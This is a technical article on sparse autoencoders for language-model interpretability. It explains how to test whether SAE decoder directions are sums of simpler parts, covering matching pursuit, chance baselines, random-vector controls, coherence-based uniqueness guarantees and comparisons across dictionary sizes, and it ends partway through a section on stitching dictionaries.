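# Decomposing sparse autoencoder decoder directions to detect hidden compositional structure

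## Sparse autoencoder latents, local codes and compositional codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They name each direction after the inputs that activate it, such as "Arabic script" or "Albert Einstein", and treat the list as an inventory of what the network represents. Some entries may be composites. For example, a direction named "blue square" may just be the sum of the network's directions for blue and for square, in which case the inventory has one entry for two things the network represents separately. The SAE's weights contain evidence about this, because a direction that is the sum of two others lies between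 them.

Many of a network's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units to catalogue. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on that model's neuron activity to get units that respond to more specific things.

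### Encoder, decoder and loss

At any chosen layer, a language model holds a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). This vector is the activation. An SAE processes it in two stages, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}.$$

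The first stage, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns negative values (in some variants also small positive ones) into zeros. Out come $m$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then uses these numbers to rebuild the activation. Written out term by term, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

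Each of the $m$ units is a latent. It has encoder weights, which determine when it is active; an activation $f_i(x)$, which is its strength on input $x$; and a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions form the dictionary, whose size $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A latent is part of the SAE, whereas a feature is a property of the input that the language model itself represents, and a feature may not have a matching latent.

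Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Ideally, the penalty would apply to L0, the number of latents active on an input, but a count gives no gradient to train on. The classic substitute is L1, the sum of the activations. L0 is still the usual summary of how sparse an SAE is. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and all eight had an average L0 between 35 and 44.

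Doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the latent's L1 penalty. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder direction at length one, and most of the arithmetic below depends on that constraint. Newer designs drop the L1 term. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient.

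### More features than dimensions

An SAE makes sense only if the model's activations really are sums of a few directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idealised case as $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature, usually zero. To read off the strength of feature $j$, take the inner product of the activation with its direction:

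$$\langle x, v_j\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j\rangle .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It depends on the cosine similarity of each pair of directions, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For vectors of length one, this is the inner product itself. Cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

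A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions exactly at right angles, but far more that are nearly so. If few features are active at once, they interfere little with each other, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small artificial networks. Superposition explains why single neurons seem to respond to a mix of features, and why SAEs are used to recover the features' directions. It doesn't explain which properties get a direction.

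### Six directions or nine

Suppose a network has to represent shapes in three colours (red, green, blue) and three forms (circle, triangle, square). It could use a compositional code, with one direction for each colour and one for each form, six in all, and represent a blue square by adding the "blue" and "square" directions. Or it could use a local code, with nine directions, one for each coloured shape, and only one of them active at a time. With ten colours and ten forms, the compositional code needs 20 directions and the local code needs 100. A third property with ten values raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000.

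The distinction comes from *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note that reworks examples from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Olah points out that the local code, though it looks wasteful, can do things the compositional code can't. It can represent a red circle together with a blue square. The compositional code would represent that pair as the sum of red, circle, blue and square, which is also the sum for a red square with a blue circle. A later neuron can also pick out arbitrary sets from a local code, such as black circles and white triangles but neither black triangles nor white circles. No weighted sum can do this from a compositional code. For the neuron to fire on black circles and white triangles, the weights for each pair of features must sum to more than its threshold, so the four weights must total more than twice the threshold. But for it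 to stay off for black triangles and white circles, the same four weights must total no more than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

Composition and superposition also draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. Four on-off neurons can label sixteen coloured shapes, but only if the shapes are treated as unrelated items that never occur together. When features combine freely, their combinations use up patterns that superposition could otherwise use to represent more features. A network can still mix the two strategies when combinations are limited. In one of Thorpe's codes, as Olah reads it, green is the sum of two neurons and square is the sum of two others. An SAE trained on such a network should ideally learn one latent for "green" and another for "square".

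Training a linear probe doesn't show whether a code is local or compositional. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, and researchers often train one to check whether a network represents some property. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the units for red circle, red triangle and red square. Olah holds that such a network still has no "red" feature, which seems right because nothing in it represents red separately from shape.

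The geometry of the directions is more informative. Suppose the six part directions are at right angles to each other, and a dictionary contains nine combination directions, each the sum of a colour and a form rescaled to length one. Then "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 1/2, because they share one of two equal parts, while "blue square" and "red circle" have a cosine similarity of 0. Nine unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would all have cosine similarities close to 0 with each other.

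### Why training favours combinations

The sparsity term in an SAE's loss favors latents for combinations over latents for their parts, even when the network is compositional and a compositional code would need fewer latents. Take an activation made of blue and square, both at strength 1, with orthogonal unit directions $b$ and $s$. An SAE with a latent for each part reconstructs $b + s$ exactly with two activations of 1. An SAE with a latent along the rescaled sum, $d = (b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$.

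| | Active latents (L0) | Sum of activations (L1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" and "square" apart | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| one "blue square" latent | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The combination is sparser by both measures and no less accurate. With $k$ parts instead of two, L1 falls from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$, so the reduction grows with $k$.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, set out this argument at length, along with the conditions it needs. The separate "blue" and "square" latents, if the SAE also has them, must switch off when "blue square" switches on, or the saving is lost. This takes some work in the encoder. A commenter on Till's post gave weights that manage it. If $u$ and $v$ are the strengths of blue and square, and the decoder directions have length one, the three latents can be

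$$\max(0,\,u-v), \qquad \max(0,\,v-u), \qquad \max\big(0,\,\sqrt{2}\,(u+v-1)\big).$$

Blue alone activates only the first latent, square alone activates only the second, and the two together activate only the third, with an activation of exactly $\sqrt{2}$. So an ordinary one-layer encoder is enough, at least when strengths are either 0 or 1.

When strengths vary, a single combination latent no longer fits every case. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the best reconstruction using only $d$ has a squared error of 0.125. Till expected a wide SAE to learn more combination latents, one for each common ratio of strengths, rather than separate latents for the parts.

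The dictionary's limited size can also lead an SAE to learn combinations. In Till's example, an SAE has room for three latents, and the model has two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. The SAE can have one latent for each feature, or drop the rare feature and use the third latent for the common pair. Suppose all strengths are 1, all directions are at right angles, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, and ignore the slight shrinkage of activations that an L1 penalty causes. A latent for the pair then lowers the penalty by $0.1 \times (2 - 1.41)$, or about 0.059, each time the pair occurs. Dropping the rare feature adds 1 to the error and removes 0.1 from the penalty each time that feature occurs, a net increase in loss of 0.9. Learning the combination therefore gives a lower loss once the pair is about fifteen times as common as the rare feature. Word and topic frequencies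 in text differ by far more than that, so the scenario is plausible. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, later confirmed that SAEs can learn combinations in artificial data where the true parts are known.

Removing the L1 term doesn't remove the incentive to learn combination latents. In a TopK SAE, a combination latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which lowers the error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs with too low an L0 mix correlated features to improve reconstruction, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. A larger dictionary doesn't help by itself either. The example of three colours and three shapes comes from Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which warns that an SAE with too many latents could memorise the nine combinations instead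 of the six parts. A dictionary with one latent for every data point would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of one, but no insight.

### When the local code is real

None of this proves that a given combination latent is an artefact, since the model itself may use a local code. Before Till wrote about the problem, Bricken and colleagues found that one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. They had expected a compositional code, with one feature for the word and another for the subject, and they acknowledged that their L1 penalty might be making the SAE too sparse.

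But Bricken and colleagues thought it likely that the model really did use a local code to some extent. Their reason is the same limit of addition as in the example of the black circles and white triangles. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its score for each possible next word would be a "the" contribution plus a "physics" contribution. If the model does better with a sharper prediction for "the" in physics than that sum allows, it needs a dedicated direction for the pair. Till read the same latents as combinations that the SAE had built from nearly orthogonal parts. Under both readings, the same inputs activate the latents. Both can also explain why the latents' directions lie close together, because Bricken and colleagues expect features with similar effects on the output to have similar directions anyway. The readings differ on whether the model also has separate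 directions for "the" and "physics", and whether the latent is close to the sum of those two directions.

### Monosemantic but not atomic

Researchers usually judge a latent by reading the inputs on which it is most active and checking whether they have one thing in common. A latent that responds to a single coherent concept is called monosemantic. A "red triangle" latent is monosemantic, but it is not atomic if the model has separate directions for red and for triangle, and reading red-triangle examples will not reveal that. An SAE can therefore score well on interpretability even if every latent in it is a composite. Leask and colleagues give atomicity, uniqueness and completeness as the three conditions for what they call canonical units. Their best-known counterexample to atomicity is a latent for Albert Einstein that decomposes into pieces such as "scientist" and "Germany".

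The workable definition is that a direction is atomic if it doesn't decompose into directions that the model also uses separately. This definition refers to the model because "atomic" can't mean simple in the everyday sense. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or less simple than "dog", and these questions have no good answer in the abstract.

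This gives the question its exact form. Till came close to it when he asked whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is approximately a linear combination of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. For a decoder direction $d$ in general, the question is whether

$$d \approx c_1 p_1 + c_2 p_2 + \dots + c_k p_k$$

for a small number $k$ of parts $p_j$ with positive weights $c_j$, where the model also uses each part without the others. Without the demand that $k$ be small the answer would always be yes, because any $n$ linearly independent directions can reproduce every vector in the space (if the signs of the parts are free). The demand for separate use is just as necessary. Any vector $d$ is the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2}(d+u)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(d-u)$, whatever $u$ may be, and most such pairs mean nothing. "Blue" counts as a part of "blue square" only if the model also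 has that direction in its activations for blue circles. The decoder weights can show that a short sum fits. Whether the model uses the parts separately is a matter for its activations and its behaviour.

The question covers only sums, but a model might combine features in other ways. Wattenberg and Viégas also worried about composite features, but their reason was that the model itself may bind features together, independently of the sparsity penalty. In one scheme they discuss, the model represents a pair by taking the outer product of the two feature vectors and compressing the result back into $n$ dimensions, so that $m$ features yield up to $m^2$ pair directions. They hoped for a principled way of "factoring" such pairs into their primitives, which a search for sums would not provide. If the compression roughly preserves angles, "blue square" and "blue circle" are nearly at right angles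 in this scheme, even though both contain blue, so the search would class each of them as atomic.

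## Setting up a decomposition and measuring what chance would give

A decomposition starts from a decoder direction $d$ of length one, in a space of $n$ dimensions, and a set of $N$ candidate parts $p_1,\dots,p_N$, also of length one. The best decomposition into at most $k$ parts has the weights that solve

$$\min_{c}\ \Big\|\,d-\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j\,p_j\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|c\|_0\le k,\quad c_j\ge 0,$$

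where $\|c\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights. Whatever the chosen parts fail to reproduce is the residual $r$. Since $d$ has length one, the parts explain a share $1-\|r\|^2$ of its squared length. At the best weights, this share equals the squared cosine similarity between $d$ and the fitted sum.

Signal-processing researchers have long studied a stricter version of the problem, which asks for the fewest parts that reproduce a vector exactly. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note in their review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Trying every subset is impractical, because there are about 1.2 trillion ways to choose four parts from 2,304 candidates, and the search would have to be repeated for each of a dictionary's thousands of directions. Practical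 methods take shortcuts, and their results depend on a few choices made before fitting.

### Where the candidates come from

The easiest candidates to obtain are the other latents of the same dictionary. They need no further training, and each already has a name and activations to check later. The latent being decomposed must be excluded because it would explain 100% of its own direction. Its near-duplicates must be excluded too, since a second "blue square" latent, active in slightly different contexts, would explain most of the direction without revealing anything about blue or square.

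A cosine cut-off of around 0.9 filters near-duplicates out of the candidates but keeps the correct components. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 to match latents between GPT-2 dictionaries, but here that value would exclude the correct components, because "blue" and "square" each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with an equal sum of the two.

The dictionary may also lack the parts altogether. Suppose it has only the nine coloured shapes from the earlier example, built from six part directions at right angles. "Blue square" then has a cosine of 1/2 with each of "blue circle", "blue triangle", "red square" and "green square". A sum of these four with positive weights explains two-thirds of "blue square", although none of them is one of its parts.

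A smaller SAE trained on the same layer is another source of candidates. It has less room for combinations, and each of its latents is active on its own set of inputs, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction separately. But a smaller SAE can miss parts too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with very uneven frequencies, and trained four SAE designs on them, each with 3,200 latents. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. If SAEs on language models behave similarly, the candidates will probably include a common part like "blue" but may not include a rare one.

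Finally, one can learn the parts from the decoder directions themselves by searching for the $N$ vectors whose short sums best reproduce the whole dictionary. Learned parts can include directions for which no existing SAE has a latent. But they fit better than fixed candidates even on data with no compositional structure, so they need a stricter control.

### Signs, number of parts and the mean direction

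SAE activations are never negative, so an SAE describes an activation as a sum of features that are present. Non-negative weights extend this reading to decoder directions: "blue square" contains some blue and some square. Signed weights always fit at least as well, but the result can be hard to read as a list of parts. In the nine-shape dictionary,

$$d_{\text{blue square}} = d_{\text{blue circle}} + d_{\text{red square}} - d_{\text{red circle}}$$

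holds exactly. The equation is good evidence of compositional geometry, but a red circle is not a part of a blue square.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi found in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) that forbidding negative weights can create spurious parts. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute it as the average difference between activations on positive and negative prompts, so it contains some features with a negative sign. In one example, a latent was strongly active on the negative prompts and hardly active on the positive ones. It had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a second latent, which was rarely active on either set. The decomposition could not give the first latent a negative weight, so it gave the second a positive one.

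Large negative components are less likely in a decoder direction than in a difference between activations, but running both the non-negative and signed fits takes little compute. A part from the non-negative fit is suspect if it disappears in the signed fit and a nearly opposite candidate appears there with a negative weight.

The fit cannot determine the number of parts, $k$, because allowing another part never lowers the explained share. "Blue square" needs two parts, and Leask and colleagues' learned decompositions used about four on average. It is safer to compute the share for every $k$ from 1 to about 8 and stop where the next part adds no more than it would for random vectors.

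Decoder directions may also share a component that isn't specific to any latent. If they all had a cosine of 0.3 with a common mean direction, that component would explain 9% of each direction's squared length. Subtracting the mean from the targets and candidates, then rescaling them to length one, removes this effect. But in a small dictionary, the subtraction can distort the directions. The mean of the nine coloured shapes contains all six parts equally, so subtracting it from "blue square" leaves positive amounts of blue and square and negative amounts of the other four parts. In a dictionary of thousands of varied latents, each part contributes little to the mean, so the subtraction causes less distortion.

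The mean also affects how to report the result for a whole dictionary. Explained variance compares the squared error with the variation around the mean, whereas the share of squared length compares it with the full squared length. If the mean of the unit-length directions has length 0.3, the variation around it is $1-0.09=0.91$. If the average squared residual is 0.23, the decomposition then explains 77% of squared length but 75% of variance.

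### Matching pursuit

The standard greedy method is orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds up the sum one part at a time:

1. Set the residual $r$ to $d$ and start with an empty list of parts.
2. Compute the inner product of $r$ with every candidate.
3. Add the candidate with the largest inner product to the list (the largest absolute value, if weights may be negative).
4. Recompute the weights of all parts on the list together, by least squares.
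5. Subtract the weighted sum from $d$ to get the new residual. Return to step 2 until the list has $k$ parts or the residual is small enough.

Plain matching pursuit skips step 4 and leaves earlier weights as they are. The difference matters only if the parts are not at right angles.

Take three parts at right angles to each other, with cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to $d$. The algorithm picks them in that order. The squared residual falls from 1 to 0.64, then to 0.39 and to 0.23, so the parts explain

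$$0.36+0.25+0.16=0.77,$$

or 77%. The refit changes nothing here, because the weight of each part is simply its cosine with $d$.

Now take two parts that each have a cosine of 0.8 with $d$ and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Adding the squares would give 128%, which is impossible; the sum counts what the two parts have in common twice. Matching pursuit gives the first part a weight of 0.8, which leaves a squared residual of 0.36. The inner product of the second part with this residual is only $0.8-0.8\times0.5=0.4$. Without a refit, the total is $0.64+0.16$, or 80%. The refit solves

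$$c_1+0.5\,c_2=0.8,\qquad 0.5\,c_1+c_2=0.8,$$

which gives both parts a weight of 0.533 and an explained share of $2\times0.8\times0.533$, or 85%. In general, if $g$ lists the cosines of the chosen parts with $d$, and $G$ is the table of their cosines with each other, the explained share with signed weights is $g^{\top}G^{-1}g$.

Greedy selection can pick a wrong part when a candidate lies close to the sum itself. Suppose $d$ is an equal sum of "blue" and "square", and the candidates also include a direction $q$ that has a cosine of 0.8 with $d$ and whose remaining component is orthogonal to both parts. The algorithm picks $q$ first, since 0.8 is more than the 0.71 for "blue" or "square". It then adds "blue", and the two explain 74% of $d$, although "blue" and "square" together would explain all of it. If the algorithm can add a third part, it picks "square", and the refit sets the weight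 of $q$ to zero. It can therefore help to run the search a few steps beyond $k$ and then drop the parts with the smallest weights.

### Non-negative least squares

For non-negative weights, step 4 has to be a least-squares fit that keeps every weight at zero or above. Clipping negative weights to zero after an ordinary fit would leave the other weights wrong. The usual algorithm keeps a set of active candidates, the ones whose weights may differ from zero:

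1. Set all weights to zero and the residual to $d$.
2. Activate the candidate with the largest positive inner product with the residual. If there is none, stop, because no change can improve the fit.
3. Solve ordinary least squares over the active candidates.
4. If a weight comes out negative, move from the old weights towards the new ones only until the first weight reaches zero. Deactivate that candidate and return to step 3.
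5. Otherwise accept the new weights, update the residual and return to step 2.

A candidate can have a high cosine with $d$ and still get no weight in a non-negative fit. Suppose two candidates have cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with $d$ and a cosine of 0.7 with each other. Once the first has its weight of 0.8, the second has an inner product of $0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = -0.06$ with the residual. Because this is negative, the non-negative fit leaves the second candidate out, while a signed fit would give it a weight of −0.12.

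Non-negative least squares doesn't limit the number of parts, so it is useless as a test when there are many candidates. Once random candidates number well over twice the dimension, they almost certainly surround the origin, so every vector is an exact sum of them with non-negative weights. With 2,304 candidates in 768 dimensions, the method would fit pure noise exactly. It should therefore run only on the short list that matching pursuit builds.

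Non-negative weights for a decoder direction should come from a fit. Feeding the direction to the SAE's encoder would be faster, but the results would be misleading. When Mayne and colleagues fed an SAE a steering vector, its most active latent had an activation of 95. When they fed it a vector of zeros, the same latent had an activation of 89, and four of the five most active latents were the same. Nearly all of the output came from the encoder's bias, which compensates for components that are present in all of the model's activations but missing from a steering vector. Scaling the vector up does not restore them. A single decoder direction is no more like a full activation than a steering vector is, so it has the same problem.

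### What random directions give

An explained share means little until one knows what the same procedure gives for unrelated directions. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In GPT-2 Small, where $n$ is 768, that is 0.036. The chance that a given candidate has a squared cosine above $s$ with $d$ is roughly $e^{-ns/2}$. Among $N$ candidates, the best one lies about where the expected number above $s$ falls to one:

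$$N e^{-ns/2}=1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s\approx\frac{2\ln N}{n}.$$

For 2,304 candidates, the best single match explains 2.0% of the squared length by chance, a cosine of 0.14. This agrees with rate-distortion theory, which studies how well a limited list of reference signals can approximate arbitrary ones. *Sparse Linear Representation* (2009) starts from Shannon's result that, for Gaussian signals in $n$ dimensions, the best single reference out of $2^{nR}$ leaves a share $2^{-2R}$ of the squared length unexplained. This share is 98% for 2,304 references in 768 dimensions.

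For $k$ parts, the same argument applies to subsets of candidates, of which there are roughly $(eN/k)^k$. To leading order, the best subset explains

$$s_k\approx\frac{2k\ln(N/k)}{n}.$$

In 768 dimensions the formula gives these shares:

| Parts ($k$) | 2,304 candidates | 49,152 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 11.8% | 18.2% |

The formula is approximate. For four parts out of 2,304, the expected squares of the four largest positive cosines sum to a little over 5%, so 5% to 7% is a reasonable range.

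Better-placed candidates would not help much. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, proved a limit for any fixed set of candidates, however well someone has arranged them. If the target is a Gaussian vector with no preferred direction, the expected unexplained share is at least

$$\binom{N}{k}^{-2/(n-k)}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k/(n-k)}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

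With the same values for $n$, $N$ and $k$, this comes to 0.90, so four parts can explain at most 10% on average. In their simulations, which used far fewer dimensions, candidates spread as evenly as possible did only slightly better than random ones.

### Why the real chance level is higher

Leask and colleagues report that their learned parts explain 55% of the variance of a GPT-2 dictionary. The 7% chance baseline is the wrong comparison for this figure, because it assumes fixed candidates and directions spread evenly over the whole space.

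Learned parts partly fit the vectors they are trained on, even if those vectors are noise. The average of $s$ unrelated directions, rescaled to length one, has a squared cosine of about $1/s$ with each of them. Suppose a dictionary has 49,152 directions, and each uses four out of 2,304 learned parts. About 85 directions then share each part, so a part that averages them can explain about 1.2% of each one's squared length, and four parts can explain nearly 5%. Using 2,304 of the directions themselves as the parts gives the same average gain, since it explains those directions completely and the rest not at all. For a dictionary of 12,288 latents and the same number of parts, the gain would be nearly 19%. Picking the best parts for each direction adds a further gain, though the two need not add up exactly. One way to remove the gain from learning is to learn the parts on some of the decoder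 directions and measure the fit on the others, after making sure that near-duplicates fall on the same side of the split.

Uneven covariance matters even more. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and the decoder directions tend to follow. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes, the vectors behave roughly as if they had only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

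dimensions. Four of 2,304 random candidates explain about a third of a random direction in 100 dimensions, against 5% to 7% in 768.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the effect of covariance in a related setting. They fixed an SAE's decoder directions at random values and trained only the other parameters, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space explained 43% of the variance in the activations. Directions drawn to match the activations' covariance explained 57%, and a fully trained SAE explained 85%. These percentages don't apply to decomposing decoder directions, because the experiment reconstructed activations, but the 14-point difference from covariance alone is large enough to take into account.

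### Fairer controls

A better control replaces the dictionary with an equal number of random vectors, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations and rescaled to length one. This follows Korznikov and colleagues, who estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens of web text. The random vectors then go through the same procedure as the real directions, with the same treatment of the mean, the same filter for near-duplicates, the same $k$ and, if the parts are learned, the same training. Only the real dictionary's excess over this control counts as evidence of composition.

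Using the covariance of the decoder directions themselves makes the control stricter, possibly too strict, because shared parts shape the covariance. For instance, the nine coloured shapes span only five dimensions, and nine random vectors from the same five dimensions would also fit each other rather well. So a dictionary that fails to beat this control may still have latents that aren't atomic.

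Each individual latent's share is compared with the whole distribution of shares among the random vectors. If the threshold is the share that only 1% of the random vectors exceed, about 490 latents in a 49,152-latent dictionary would pass by chance.

Random vectors have not been through SAE training and contain none of the structure of text, so a useful second control is the dictionary of an SAE trained on a language model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on randomised versions of several open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to test whether the usual quality scores can distinguish a trained model from a random one. For the interpretability score, a language model describes each latent from examples and then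 uses the description to judge where the latent is active. The trained and randomised models got similar scores in many settings. The score dropped to near chance only when the researchers replaced the vector for each token with fresh noise at every occurrence.

Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse structure in the text may survive layers with random weights, or that such layers may even add some. A decomposition could also detect this structure. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so even with random weights, its activations are sums of a vector for the current token and vectors derived from earlier tokens. An SAE trained on these activations might learn latents for frequent pairs of tokens, and the decoder directions of those latents could decompose neatly even though the model has learned nothing.

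Heap and colleagues randomised the models in several ways. One version keeps the trained token vectors, but related words may already share directions in these, so it is cleaner to randomise them too, drawing each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the original. This keeps the weights at their trained scale, which the model's original starting weights do not have. The control is still imperfect, because latents from the randomised models tend to respond to one or a few specific tokens, even in late layers. Their dictionaries therefore differ from real ones in more than the absence of learning.

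A low explained share is ambiguous too. SAE training starts from random decoder directions, and Korznikov and colleagues found that in one of their runs most directions were still close to their starting points after 10% of training, with cosines around 0.8. By then reconstruction was close to its final quality. If a direction kept a cosine of 0.8 with its random start, 64% of its squared length would lie along that start, and no set of meaningful parts could explain much of that portion. This overlap is worth measuring when the starting weights are available.

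### When only one short sum fits

A decomposition can fit far better than chance even when others fit equally well. In the nine-shape dictionary, for instance, "blue square" plus "red circle" is the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square", so no algorithm can tell the two pairs apart from their sum.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave a condition that rules such cases out. Let $\mu$, the mutual coherence, be the largest absolute cosine between two different candidates. If $d$ is an exact sum of fewer than

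$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

parts, then no other sum with as few parts gives $d$.

The proof is short. If two different sums give $d$, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of candidates that equals zero. Say it has $s$ nonzero weights $w_i$, of which $w_1$ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $p_1$ gives

$$|w_1|=\Big|\sum_{i\ge2}w_i\langle p_i,p_1\rangle\Big|\le(s-1)\,\mu\,|w_1|,$$

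so $s$ is at least $1+1/\mu$. The two sums together must therefore have at least that many parts, which is impossible if each has fewer than half. Bruckstein and colleagues also prove that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right parts whenever the condition holds.

The condition guarantees recovery of $k$ parts only if $\mu$ is below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for two parts and 1/7 for four. Among 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.18, which is low enough to guarantee three parts. At $\mu=0.7$ the limit is 1.2 parts, so not even two are guaranteed. SAE dictionaries can easily be that coherent. Mayne and colleagues found a pair with a cosine of −0.82, and one such pair in a dictionary is enough for the guarantee to fail.

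A decomposition can still be right when the condition fails, because $\mu$ depends only on the pair of candidates with the largest cosine, which may have nothing to do with $d$. Tropp's *Greed is Good* uses a finer measure, cumulative coherence, which adds up the largest cosines between one candidate and several others. It can give a stronger guarantee when most cosines in the dictionary are small, but its guarantee for two parts still fails if a single pair has a cosine of 0.7.

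These guarantees also assume that the sum is exact, and sums fitted to decoder directions usually leave a sizeable residual. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that noise generally makes the search for sparse sums unstable, but shows that the search can be stable if the sum is short enough and the candidates are favourably arranged.

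One can check a single latent's decomposition directly by removing each chosen part from the candidates in turn and fitting again. If removing "blue" lowers the explained share from 90% to 55%, no other candidate can take its place. If the share only falls to 88% because a "navy" latent replaces it, the fit does not determine which of the two is the part.

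## Comparing latents across dictionaries of different sizes and training runs

If a large dictionary contains "blue square", a smaller one trained on the same layer may have had room only for "blue" and "square". Comparing individual latents across the two dictionaries can therefore reveal compositions. But the larger dictionary also has narrower versions of broad latents, and latents for things the smaller one missed, so the comparison has to distinguish these from latents that are sums of the smaller dictionary's latents.

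### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. The next had three, and the largest had many more. They use the term feature splitting for cases where several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a small one. Of the three base64 latents, one was active mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text. The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. The digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token can't follow the first.

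The refinement did not form a tree, because latents of one dictionary could both split and merge to give the latents of the next. Small dictionaries often had latents for a word in any context, or for a context regardless of the word, where larger ones had latents for a particular word in a particular context. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose can therefore descend from two broader latents, as we would expect if it were composed of them. Bricken and colleagues instead conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of narrow features, which smaller dictionaries summarise.

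Splitting and composition are geometrically similar. In the comments on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which introduced the comparison method described below, Bussmann and Leask mention a weekday latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents. In a dictionary of 49,152, it splits into latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and its direction is close to the mean of theirs. Suppose the seven day directions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Each then has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+6\times0.5)/7}$, or 0.76, with their mean, so the weekday direction accounts for about 57% of the squared norm of the Monday direction. The other 43% comes from what distinguishes Monday from the other days. The direction of a split latent is therefore also a sum of a parent component and a remainder. Whether the latent is compositional depends on whether the smaller dictionary also has directions for the remainder.

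### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed the method from that post into a systematic comparison, which they call SAE stitching. It builds a hybrid SAE from latents of a smaller dictionary and latents of a larger one:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j\in L} f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

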